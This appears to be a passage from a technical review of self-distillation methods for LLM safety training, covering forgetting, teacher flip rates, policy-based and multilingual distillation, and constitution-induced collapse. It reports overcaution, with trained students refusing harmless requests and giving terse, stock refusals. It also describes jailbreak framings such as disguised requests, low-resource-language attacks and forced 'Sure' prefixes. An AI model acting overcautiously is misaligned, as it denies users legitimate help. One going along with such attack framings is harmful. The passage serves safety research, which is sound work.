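| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 6.9 (KL 52.4) | 26.2 (KL 61.1) | 1.6 (KL 2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 (KL 39.3) | 28.9 (KL 48.4) | 0.3 (KL 4.1) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 (KL 25.0) | 6.2 (KL 47.8) | 0.6 (KL 1.5) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 (KL 3.0) | 11.9 (KL 9.2) | 0.5 (KL 0.4) |

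Self-SFT caused more forgetting of general knowledge than SFT on the larger model's answers, so using the model's own text did not prevent forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of every pass through the data, with the same SFT loss, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. They tested this on two Qwen models and two tasks. Of the experiments on forgetting covered here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of on-policy sampling. It also suggests a way to reduce forgetting that takes far less work than generating rollouts at every step. ThinkSafe could regenerate its data in the same way.

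The small models in the table were trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the peak rate in OPSA, and a higher rate makes large capability losses more likely. At a rate of 0.00001, Self-SFT caused less forgetting but did not reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

The results also weaken the claim that distance predicts forgetting. In both general-knowledge rows, Self-SFT moved the model less than the other form of SFT but reduced accuracy more. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Large shifts tend to go with large losses, but a difference in KL between two similar methods is a poor guide to which causes more forgetting.

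The evidence for self-distillation itself is mixed. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three tasks, and self-distillation was the only method they tested that improved the new task without a significant loss on general benchmarks. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, obtained less favourable results when they ran the same method on four other models. After tool-use training, three of the models retained more general ability with self-distillation than with SFT but learned less of the new task. On one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, the average over five general benchmarks stayed at exactly 65.98%, while tool-use accuracy fell from 52.57% to 35.05%. The fourth model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, learned slightly more with self-distillation than with SFT but retained less general ability.

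Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and two of their models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had already reported that their own method does worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, because small models make poor use of the example in the teacher's prompt. The Llama result is still a useful warning for safety training, where a method can preserve reasoning simply because it changes the model too little.

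### Updates where teacher and student disagree

The KL loss has no gradient where the teacher's and student's predictions match. If an instruction changes the teacher's predictions at only a few positions, training should therefore leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

Fu and colleagues measured where the teacher's and student's predictions differ. They used 500 answers that the smallest Qwen3 model had written before any safety training, half to plain harmful requests and half to disguised ones. At each position, they computed the average of forward and reverse KL between the teacher, with its strict instruction, and each of three students: the original model, one trained with ThinkSafe and one trained with OPSA.

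For the untrained student, the gap peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about the 30th. Among tokens that occurred at least 15 times, those with the largest gaps included openings of compliant answers, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting, such as "Title" and the asterisks that start bold text. These gaps might have been large only because the tokens appear early, so Fu and colleagues subtracted the average gap at the positions where each token occurred, but most of the gap remained. ThinkSafe reduced the gap for several of the compliant openings but left it high for the formatting tokens and for variant forms of some words. OPSA came closer to the teacher across both positions and tokens.

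The analysis supports the idea that a short stretch of text determines whether the model refuses, but it is less convincing as a comparison of the two methods. OPSA is trained to minimise the same measure the analysis uses, the average of forward and reverse KL against this same teacher, so it should do well whether or not the resulting model is safer. The texts also come from the untrained model, and ThinkSafe hardly ever trains the student on prefixes like "Sure, here is". A large gap on those prefixes is therefore a sign of exposure bias and not necessarily of a wasteful gradient.

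Although the gap per token peaks near the start, most of the training signal can come from later tokens, because the OPSA formula does not divide by length. For example, if the gap averages 2 nats over the first 10 tokens and 0.05 nats over the next 2,000, the first 10 contribute 20 nats to the loss and the rest contribute 100. Fu and colleagues argue that SFT spreads its gradients over the whole answer and disturbs reasoning in the process, but this analysis covers only harmful requests and does not measure gradients or reasoning.

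Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues noticed that their student models sometimes began responses with phrases such as "Based on the text...", copied from a teacher whose prompt included a text. They removed these openings by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens. In safety training, the same fix would discard the positions where the teacher's correction is largest.

Matching probabilities has this advantage on stored answers too, so it is not by itself an argument for fresh rollouts. Zhu and colleagues tested it on stored answers by giving the teacher the correct answer and training the student to match the teacher's probabilities along that same fixed answer. Compared with SFT on the same tool-use data, this raised the average on general benchmarks only slightly, by between 0.04 and 0.81 points depending on the model. Lee and colleagues saw a larger gain from matching a frozen copy without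 any added instruction, which mainly keeps the student close to the starting model.

### The shared target

There is a serious objection to crediting on-policy sampling with a smaller shift. Suppose that SFT trains on an unlimited number of answers sampled from the instructed teacher, without a filter. Apart from a constant, its loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

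where p_T stands for the teacher's probabilities, p_S for the student's, and the formula leaves out the request and the instruction. The OPSA objective differs only in that the student writes the answers y. Both losses are zero when the student matches the teacher after every prefix, and a student flexible enough to do so would end up as the same model either way. Its distance from the starting point would also be the same, because the teacher alone determines it. *iSDFT* (2026) makes the on-policy half of this point: for any given prefix from the student, the solution that self-distillation prefers is the teacher itself. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical paper, has learning guarantees for both self-distillation and SFT, and finds little difference between them on a single task.

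When reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, many different models are acceptable. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove, for yes-or-no rewards and under simplifying assumptions, that on-policy reinforcement learning converges to the acceptable model closest to the starting one. The comparison with self-distillation fails here because the teacher's probabilities define a single target, which leaves no choice among acceptable models.

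A two-token answer shows what can still differ. Suppose that an answer to a harmful request begins with "Sure" or "Sorry" and continues with "here" or "but". The probabilities are invented:

| Position | Student at the start | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| First token | "Sure" 0.90, "Sorry" 0.10 | "Sure" 0.10, "Sorry" 0.90 |
| After "Sure" | "here" 0.90, "but" 0.10 | "here" 0.40, "but" 0.60 |
| After "Sorry" | "here" 0.10, "but" 0.90 | "here" 0.10, "but" 0.90 |

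A student that matches the teacher everywhere writes "Sure, here" 4% of the time, compared with 81% for the starting model. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 2.25 nats, whichever training method produced it.

Real training stops earlier, when the two methods have trained the student on different prefixes. Only 10% of the teacher's answers begin with "Sure", compared with 90% of the student's first rollouts. The gradient on "here" after "Sure" is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 whenever that prefix occurs. Averaged over all answers, it is 0.05 for SFT and 0.45 for on-policy training. At the first token, both methods have an average gradient of 0.80 on "Sure". SFT will therefore correct the opening long before it teaches the student to recover from a bad opening.

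In the extreme case, a student learns the teacher's first token perfectly but learns nothing about what follows "Sure". It writes "Sure, here" 9% of the time, and if an attacker forces it to start with "Sure", it continues with "here" 90% of the time, compared with the teacher's 40%. Its divergence from the starting model is 1.76 nats, less than that of a more thoroughly trained student. On-policy training covers more prefixes, so it can shift the model further and, in this example, make it safer.

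Sampling noise has the opposite effect. After "Sorry", teacher and student agree, so the full KL loss changes nothing there. But if nine of the ten answers in the training set begin with "Sorry", there is a 39% chance that all nine continue with "but". SFT then pushes the probability of "here" towards zero, even though the student already matched the teacher. A long reasoning passage has thousands of such positions, and ThinkSafe has only one sampled answer for each request. Whether SFT ends up further from the starting model than on-policy training depends on how this unnecessary movement compares with the movement SFT misses.

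ThinkSafe's filter also changes the target. In the example, a perfect classifier would discard every "Sure, here", so the ideal student would never write it. That student would have to change more than a student that copies the unfiltered teacher.

Several experiments on forgetting fit this analysis. In *RL's Razor*, SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated the labels that solve the task with the least possible shift, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on well-chosen fixed targets can therefore limit forgetting at least as well as on-policy sampling.

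Self-SFT, however, shows that a good target is not enough to preserve capability. *RL's Razor* proves that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the fully correct distribution closest to that model, as measured by one direction of KL. Self-SFT trains toward that distribution, yet small models lost up to 35 points. The drop presumably came from training repeatedly on a few samples per question at a high learning rate, while the model moved away from the text it was training on. Drawing fresh samples at each pass avoided most of the drop.

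Li and colleagues provide the clearest case of on-policy training that removes ability. Their student was JustRL-1.5B, a DeepSeek reasoning model with additional reinforcement learning, and their teacher was the same model before that additional training. Although the student wrote all the training text itself, on-policy distillation from this weaker teacher returned it almost exactly to its old level in mathematics.

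### Conditions for on-policy distillation to work at all

Li and colleagues conclude from experiments with several pairs of models that on-policy distillation succeeds only if two conditions hold. The teacher and student need compatible "thinking patterns", which the researchers measure by how much the two models' most likely next tokens overlap. The teacher must also offer something the student did not get from its own training, and a higher benchmark score does not prove that it does.

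To test the condition on thinking patterns, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model separately with two 4-billion-parameter teachers of roughly equal ability in mathematics. One was Qwen's ordinary chat model, and the other was a base model trained with GRPO. The tokens the GRPO teacher rated most likely overlapped more with the student's from the start, and this teacher produced a better student. The chat model's overlap with its student caught up later in training, but that student's accuracy did not.

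To test whether a stronger teacher is enough for a student to improve, Li and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with two stronger teachers. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between the two models. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the student's own family, slightly stronger than JustRL, the student did not improve. This larger model had been trained on the same data and by the same recipe as the student, and Li and colleagues infer that the student had little new to learn from it. In the successful run, the tokens that were likely under both models held 97% to 99% of the probability. Training on those shared tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on all of the student's likely tokens, so the training mostly changed how the student chose among tokens it was already likely to produce.

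Off-policy training can repair a poor match between student and teacher. When the base model was trained with SFT on 200,000 answers from the chat model before on-policy distillation, it did better than with on-policy distillation alone, and the advantage lasted to the end of training. A student that rarely writes anything resembling a refusal may therefore need some training on fixed answers before its own rollouts become useful.

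OPSA seems to meet the requirement for compatible patterns easily, because teacher and student start with the same parameters. But the teacher's instruction can still make their patterns differ. A teacher instructed to refuse briefly may predict different tokens from a student that usually reasons for a thousand tokens first. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had difficulty making such a large change in style when they tried to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length.

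The requirement that the teacher provide something new is harder to meet. A teacher with the same parameters as the student has only one advantage, which is the instruction it is given. If the instruction to refuse barely changes the model's probabilities on some harmful request, the teacher will assign the student's harmful answer about the same probability as the student does, and training will have almost nothing to correct.

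## Making the teacher safer than the student

In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues gave the teacher a worked solution. Harmful requests have no equivalent, because a good refusal can be one sentence or a paragraph, with or without reasons, and some requests are best answered in part. The teacher gets an instruction instead, which usually contains no knowledge that the model lacks. The instruction can only make the model more likely to write safe answers it could already write, and some instructions do this much better than others.

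### The teacher flip rate

Fu and colleagues rank instructions by a measure that requires no training, the teacher flip rate (TFR). For a context c, it is the share of harmful requests on which the context turns the model's unsafe answer into a safe one:

$$\text{TFR}(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}_h|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_h} \mathbf{1}\big[f(q) \text{ is unsafe and } f(c, q) \text{ is safe}\big]$$

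Here Q_h is a set of harmful requests, f(q) is the untrained model's answer to the request q alone, and f(c, q) is its answer when the context c comes before the request. The bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The model picks the most likely token at every step, so each request has only one answer with the context and one without. Llama Guard classifies each answer as safe or unsafe.

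The flip rate's denominator includes requests that the model already refuses, so a model that is unsafe on 30% of requests cannot have a flip rate above 30%, even with a perfect context. The flip rate can therefore rank contexts for one model but is poor for comparing models. It also covers only answers that the teacher writes from the beginning. In training, the teacher must continue the student's text, and an instruction that makes it open with a refusal may not make it stop halfway through a harmful answer.

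To find a good context, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions. These varied in strictness, length, framing and style of refusal, and in whether they listed forbidden evasions, such as presenting the answer as academic or fictional. They chose the candidate with the highest flip rate on HarmBench. HarmBench is also one of the tests in their composite safety score, so the chosen context had a slight advantage there.

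They then checked whether the flip rate predicts training results, using three contexts from the pool and three small models. The weakest context was a single sentence: "As a responsible model, never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently." The middle one required a short refusal and ruled out academic, educational and hypothetical framings. The strictest was the context used in the main OPSA runs. Each training set had 96 harmful requests and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. The table gives the averages over these mixtures for the smallest Qwen3 model. WildBenign is the harmless part of WildJailbreak.

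| Context | Flip rate | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, WildBenign | Composite safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 11.0% | 73.0% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 64.2 |
| Middle | 71.3% | 11.4% | 9.8% | 24.8% | 81.9 |
| Strictest | 77.5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 23.5% | 84.4 |

The untrained model had a composite score of 59.8, so training with the weakest context achieved little. The order was the same on the other two models. The score rose from 78.6 with the weakest context to 88.4 with the strictest on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 61.0 to 73.0 on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

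Within each model, Fu and colleagues found a perfect rank correlation between a context's higher flip rate and a less harmful trained student. This is weak evidence because three contexts per model would produce a perfect match by chance one time in six. The three models are not independent tests either, because the order of the contexts by flip rate is the same on all of them. The two better contexts are also longer than the weakest and list what the model must not do, which could explain the difference in harmfulness just as well.

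The experiment shows that a context with a very low flip rate makes a poor teacher. It is less clear whether the flip rate can be used to choose the best of several good contexts, since the middle and strictest ones differ by only 1 to 2.5 points on each model. Training with more of the 30 contexts would test this better.

Results in Fu and colleagues' appendix contradict their claim that over-refusal does not increase as the flip rate rises. On the smallest model, refusals on WildBenign rose from 0.3% with the weakest context to about 24% with the other two. Between the weakest and strictest contexts, they rose from 0% to 19.0% on the larger Qwen3 model and from 4.1% to 16.5% on the DeepSeek model. Refusals on XSTest also rose on all three models. The composite score still improved because harmful answers fell by much more and carry more weight.

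Refusal rates varied a lot between training mixtures, with a standard deviation of 18 points for the strictest context on the smallest model. Small training sets may be part of the problem, because the same model refused only 7.6% of WildBenign after training on all 40,000 requests. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model still refused 20.8% after the full training, so more data does not reliably solve it.

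### A separate instruction for harmless requests

The search over 30 contexts covered only the instruction to refuse, not OPSA's second context, the instruction to help with harmless requests. Ranking candidates for the second context by a similar flip rate would be difficult, because the untrained models almost never refuse harmless requests, so there are very few refusals for an instruction to turn into answers. The smallest Qwen3 model refused 0.2% of WildBenign and 3.2% of XSTest.

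The second context probably matters more later in training. As the student learns to refuse harmful requests, it starts to refuse some harmless ones that resemble them. The teacher gives those refusals a low probability, so training makes them less likely. Given the rates above, this correction often seems too weak.

The harmless context also makes it dangerous to mislabel a harmful request as harmless, because the teacher's prompt then forbids a refusal and the student learns to comply.

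### From a written policy to training requests

OPSA depends on a labelled set of requests, which may not exist when a new rule comes into force. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, start from the text of the rule instead. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that spread quickly in early 2026. Chinese agencies published security advice about it in March, well before anyone had collected training examples. PolicyAlign has three steps:

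1. A strong model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it, covering different categories, levels of severity and wordings.
2. A filter keeps the requests on which the policy changes the model's behaviour most.
3. On-policy self-distillation trains the student on those requests, with the policy as the teacher's privileged context.

The filter gives each request q a sensitivity score. The teacher, with the policy in its prompt, writes an answer y_T, and the student, without the policy, writes an answer y_S. The software then computes how likely each answer is under the student:

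$$s(q) = \frac{1}{|y_S|}\log p_\theta(y_S \mid q) - \frac{1}{|y_T|}\log p_\theta(y_T \mid q)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable. If the student's own answer has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token and the teacher's refusal has −1.5, the score is 1.2, and the request is a good candidate for training. If the student already refuses, the two averages might be −0.3 and −0.4, for a score of 0.1.

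Unlike the flip rate, the sensitivity score compares requests for a fixed policy and needs no safety classifier. It therefore measures how much the answer changes but not whether the change is an improvement, so a policy that only made answers more formal could also raise the score.

Averaging over tokens can also produce a low score when the policy has completely changed the outcome. Suppose the teacher's refusal has 100 tokens, the student gives the first one a probability of 0.001, and the rest are as predictable as the student's own text. The average is then −0.37 and the score is 0.07, lower than for the request that the student already refuses. The score works best when the teacher's answer differs from the student's throughout.

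Filtering the training requests reduced attack success more than choosing the same number at random. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using two tests of disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate was 62.3% before training, 25.9% after training on random requests and 12.4% after training on filtered ones. On Fortress, a set of requests about national security and public safety, the figures were 61.0%, 28.0% and 15.8%. On each test, distillation without the filter achieved roughly three quarters of the improvement seen with it. Compliance with XSTest's harmless requests was similar with and without the filter.

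Wu and colleagues also varied the number of training requests. Safety improved when they increased it from 500 to 1,000 and again, by a smaller amount, from 1,000 to 2,000. The method needs little computation. The main runs used 6,400 rollouts (50 steps of 128), each at most 512 tokens long, while OPSA's three passes over SafeChain use about 120,000. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 10 GPU hours.

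PolicyAlign trains only on harmful requests, so it has no equivalent of OPSA's second context to keep the student from refusing too much and must rely on the policy itself. A policy describes what is unsafe and lets the teacher decide whether to refuse, whereas OPSA's context is an instruction to refuse every time. Training still made the 7-billion-parameter model somewhat more cautious, with full compliance with XSTest's harmless requests falling from 94.4% to 88.8%.

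### Medical, legal and financial policies

For general safety, Wu and colleagues used a profile of generative-AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also trained separate versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on three professional codes: the American Bar Association's rules of conduct, the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals and the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. They lightly rewrote each document as a set of instructions. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of answers to unsafe requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

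| Domain | Test | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | GuardSet-X | 3.94 | 2.08 |
| Finance | GuardSet-X | 4.29 | 2.21 |
| Finance | TRIDENT | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| Medicine | MedSafetyBench | 1.75 | 1.10 |

Financial and medical knowledge barely changed. Accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts, stayed at 42%, and accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 58.9% to 57.3%. Compliance with harmless financial requests fell from 99.9% to 99.3%. SFT on written answers harmed both kinds of knowledge more.

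On GuardSet-X, where the untrained model did worst, the trained model still scores above 2, which is well short of harmless. The medical test's designers defined medical safety by the American Medical Association's principles, which are also the source of the medical training policy. The test is therefore a fair way to check whether the model learned that policy, but it measures medical safety only narrowly.

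The experiments do not test the method on new policies, which are the situation that motivates it. All three professional codes are long established and probably well covered in the Qwen model's training data, so its teacher may need little prompting to apply them. A notice published last month about a new kind of software could contain rules and risks that neither the teacher nor the model that writes the requests can interpret correctly. Wu and colleagues also point out that real policies can be long, ambiguous or in conflict with one another, and that someone may have to interpret them before distillation.

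### One language as the teacher of another

Sometimes a model can behave safely but does so only under certain conditions. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model failed on 2.5% of the requests in English and 69.5% of the same requests in Swahili. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* introduces MSD, a method that uses the model's behaviour in English to train its behaviour in other languages.

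The student receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher receives the same request, its English translation, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. The on-policy version trains the student on its own answers, and the off-policy version trains it on the teacher's. Both train the student to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities. Both need translated requests, but neither needs anyone to write or translate answers.

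The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The other six test languages, including Swahili and Javanese, did not appear in training. The table shows failure rates on MultiJail, averaged over all ten languages. A failure is an answer that GPT-4o judged unsafe or invalid (unintelligible or off topic). The teacher is the model before this training, with the extra context in its prompt.

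| Model | Untrained | Teacher | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% | 5.7% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

On Llama 3, on-policy training reduced failures from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although neither language was in the training data. The gap between student and teacher probabilities shrank by 30% in the six new languages and by 34% in the four training languages. So the student learned something more general than refusal phrases in particular languages. The failure rates do not show whether the student also refuses more harmless requests in those languages.

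The two students have the same teacher and loss and differ only in the source of their training text, so the table is useful evidence on whether fresh rollouts matter for safety. On-policy training was clearly better on Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, and about equal to off-policy training on the other two models. Results followed the same pattern on a second set of 500 translated requests, from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

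Qwen3's failure rate remained at about 10%, mainly because of Swahili, where on-policy training only lowered it from 94.9% to 67.6%. Most of the remaining failures were invalid answers, and only 6.7% of all the answers were unsafe. The model had learned to recognise harmful requests, but the training could not teach it Swahili. In one example, the untrained model misread a Swahili question about prostitution as a question about a wedding. After training, its English reasoning identified the request as harmful, but its Swahili answer was nonsense.

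*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* also tests showing the teacher a finished refusal, the closest available thing to a worked solution. The table compares Llama 3 students trained on-policy with teachers that had different contexts. MMMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 15 languages.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Failures on MultiJail | Accuracy on MMMLU |
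|---|---|---|
| A finished refusal | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| English translation only | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| Instruction to reason in English only | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| Translation and instruction | 2.0% | 48.2% |
| (Untrained model) | 21.2% | 48.2% |

Showing the teacher a refusal produced the least safe student and did the most damage. The student's accuracy of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers to many of them. According to the paper, the damage occurs because the teacher can copy the refusal from its prompt without assessing the request, and the student learns the habit of refusing.

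That cannot be the whole explanation, because the student also lost 18 points when its teacher's context contained only the English translation and no refusal. On Qwen3, none of the four contexts lowered the MMMLU score. The choice of context can evidently determine whether a model keeps its general ability, but these results do not explain why Llama 3 was so much more fragile than Qwen3.

Giving the teacher a good context worked slightly better than using a larger teacher. When Qwen3-32B taught Qwen3-8B on the student's own answers, the student failed on 12.1% of MultiJail. When the teacher was a copy of the 8B model given the translation and the instruction, the student failed on 11.1%, using the version of MSD that weights all tokens equally.

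### A fixed or a moving teacher

The student in PolicyAlign became safer than the teacher it started with. That teacher, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model with the policy in its prompt, gave harmful answers to 19.3% of requests, averaged over four tests. The trained student gave harmful answers to 7.0% with no policy in its prompt. A student that exactly matched a fixed teacher would give harmful answers as often as the teacher.

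One possible reason is that PolicyAlign also updates the teacher. After each training step, it moves the teacher's parameters 1% of the way towards the student's. As the student gets safer, so does the teacher, and the policy in the teacher's prompt may keep it slightly safer than the student.

The choice of training requests may also affect how safe the student becomes. With the policy in its prompt, the untrained model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the plain requests in StrongReject but to 33.3% of the WildJailbreak requests, many of which disguise their purpose. If the training requests are mostly plain, the student learns from a teacher that nearly always responds safely, and it may then refuse disguised requests that the teacher would have answered harmfully. The Llama 3 results weakly support this, since the student did slightly better on MultiJail than its teacher, whose parameters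 were fixed.

Moving the teacher can also make results worse. In a test of MSD on Qwen3, moving the teacher by 1% per step increased failures on MultiJail from 10.0% to 12.0% and lowered accuracy on multilingual mathematics from 74.0% to 69.4%, though failures on the PKU-SafeRLHF requests fell by about one point. At 5% per step, failures on MultiJail reached 35.5%, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model. The likely cause is that the teacher picks up the student's mistakes and then trains the student on them.

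PolicyAlign may avoid this because its runs are short. If each step replaces 1% of the teacher, the starting model still makes up about 60% of it after 50 steps, but would make up less than 1% after 500. A fixed teacher is the safer choice for long runs, at least until someone tests both kinds of teacher with the same data and number of steps.

### Models with little safe behaviour to bring out

All of these methods depend on a model that behaves safely under some condition, whether it is ordered to refuse, given a policy or asked in English. Fu and colleagues list this as a limitation of OPSA and expect smaller gains on models that have lost more of their safety behaviour in later training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* warns more strongly that a student may inherit or even amplify the failures of a teacher with weak safeguards.

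The clearest case is the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which gave harmful answers to 88.2% of HarmBench before training. It had plenty of room to improve, but the strictest context flipped only 54.3% of the requests, compared with 77.5% for the smallest Qwen3 model, which started with a slightly lower rate of harmful answers. After the small training runs with that context, the DeepSeek model still gave harmful answers to 34.7% of HarmBench, compared with 5.1% for the Qwen3 model.

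The DeepSeek model may be failing because it is bad at following instructions, not because it has lost safety knowledge. The context already labels the request as harmful, so the teacher only has to follow the instruction. If poor instruction-following is the cause, general instruction training could help more than safety data. PolicyAlign's teacher has a harder task because it must read a policy and decide for itself whether a request violates it.

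Developers can measure the flip rate in a few minutes before they start training. If no context flips most of a model's unsafe answers to safe ones, the same model with a different prompt is unlikely to be a good enough teacher. In that case, developers can instead train the teacher separately, steer its internal activations, or begin with ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers from another model.

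## When the student's answers become short and over-cautious

A context that makes nearly all of a model's unsafe answers safe can still make the model a poor teacher. A safety policy in the prompt may also make the model's answers short and guarded, and self-distillation then passes all of these changes on to the student.

### Collapse under a constitution

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model that takes images as well as text. The teacher's privileged context was a constitution, a page of principles about which requests are risky and how to answer at each level of risk. They trained the student with a reverse KL loss for three passes over about 9,000 requests (the subsets they list add up to 8,300). More than half of the requests concerned safety, and the rest were general requests and 300 harmless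 ones that look harmful.

Judge models compared the student's answers with the original model's, so the original model scores 50 by definition. On BeaverTails-V, a set of safety tests with images, the student's win rate rose to 64.5 for safety but fell to 25.0 for helpfulness. On SPA-VL, a similar set, it was 54.0 for safety and 21.6 for helpfulness. The judges were told to compare helpfulness only when both answers were harmless, so the student should not have lost points for declining a request that the original model had answered dangerously.

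One request was about training elephants for circuses. The original model described the usual methods and added that animal welfare organisations condemn them. The student opened with "can't help with that", wrote a few sentences about cruelty and offered to suggest sanctuaries. Wen and colleagues also sampled 16 answers to each of 50 questions. The student's answers were much shorter and more alike than the original model's, with fewer reasoned explanations and more stock phrases.

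On VLGuard, the only benchmark in the study that counts refusals of harmless requests, the student's compliance with those requests rose from 95.0% to 96.6%. Its over-caution appeared mostly as thin answers rather than refusals. General ability fell moderately, from 74.8% to 71.1% on MathVista (mathematics with figures) and from 74.3 to 69.6 on LLaVA-Wilder (open questions about images).

### Was the student copying its context?

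In mathematics, a student can learn phrases from a solution that only the teacher sees. Wen and colleagues checked for this by measuring the Jaccard similarity (the number of words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either) between the privileged context and the answers. The average was at most 0.08 for every version of the method they tried.

The low overlap rules out recitation of the context, but the measure can understate copying when one text is much longer than the other. An answer with 40 different words, all taken from a constitution with 400, would score only 0.10. The measure also cannot detect a copied structure. Under the constitution, the model should refuse high-risk requests, give the reason and redirect the user to harmless alternatives, and the elephant answer does these three things in that order.

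### From a terse teacher to a terser student

Wen and colleagues trace the collapse to the teacher. They report that the constitution makes the teacher more likely to give short, cautious answers, and they argue that reverse KL exaggerates this shift. If the teacher would refuse briefly 70% of the time and explain at length 30% of the time, a student that always refuses briefly has a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, because reverse KL is averaged over the student's own answers. Its forward KL would be infinite. A student that cannot match both kinds of answer can therefore drop the long one and still have a low reverse KL.

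A variant of the method partly supports this argument. With forward KL added at positions where the teacher was uncertain, helpfulness on BeaverTails-V recovered to 45.9, but safety fell to 50.8, no better than the original model. Reverse KL also does not always make a model more cautious. In the KL comparison by Fu and colleagues, which used text requests and a different context, it led to slightly fewer needless refusals than forward KL.

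The last part of the explanation is that pressure towards safety spills over into expressiveness, by which Wen and colleagues mean length, variety and explanation. They represent an answer as a point y in a continuous space and write the teacher's distribution as

$$P_T(y \mid x, c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(-[\alpha E(y \mid x) + \beta U(y \mid x, c)]\big)$$

where x is the request and c the constitution. The "energy" E is low for answers that the model would naturally give, and U is low for answers that satisfy the constitution. The weights α and β set their relative strength, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training then moves the student's answer downhill on the total, αE + βU.

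Two coordinates describe the movement: y^H for expressiveness and y^S for how far the answer goes towards a violation. The two directions need not be at right angles, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. If the constitution penalises only answers beyond some safety limit, and its penalty dominates everything else, expressiveness changes at the rate

$$v^H \approx \frac{\rho\,\beta\eta}{1-\rho^2}\,\max\big(0,\; y^S - y^S_{\text{limit}}\big)$$

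where η is the steepness of the penalty. With ρ = 0, the safety penalty leaves expressiveness alone. With ρ = −0.5, and with βη times the overshoot equal to 1, the violation coordinate changes by −1.33 and expressiveness by −0.67. The model loses half a unit of expressiveness for each unit of safety, although nothing in the penalty concerns expressiveness.

For tasks with a known solution, the same model gives

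$$v^H \approx -\beta\gamma\,(y^H - L^*)$$

where γ is the strength of the pull and L* is the solution's own level of expressiveness. A worked solution therefore draws the student towards a particular length, while a constitution only pushes it away from a boundary.

The answer lengths, loss of variety, word overlap and benchmark scores are measurements, but the geometry is an assumption. Wen and colleagues never measure ρ, which must be negative for the argument to hold. If ρ were positive, the formula would predict that safety pressure makes answers more expressive. The predicted loss of expressiveness also depends on reading expressiveness off a slanted axis. In the example, projecting the step at right angles onto the expressiveness direction gives −0.67 + 0.5 × 1.33, which is zero.

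The derivation also assumes that the constitution has little direct effect on expressiveness. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the teacher becomes terse when the constitution is in its prompt. A simpler explanation is that the student became terse by learning to match a terse teacher, which requires no coupling between directions.

An experiment in the appendix supports the simpler reading. Removing the constitution from 15% of the safety requests raised helpfulness on BeaverTails-V only from 21.4 to 22.2. Replacing the teacher with a recalibrated one on the same requests raised it to 81.3.

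### Recalibrating the teacher first

The recalibrated teacher is the main idea of COPSD (Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation), the remedy that Wen and colleagues propose. It adds a stage of off-policy fine-tuning before distillation:

1. For general requests, the base model writes answers in its usual style. These go into the training set with the constitution in the prompt, so the teacher learns that a constitution is no reason to change how it answers an ordinary question.
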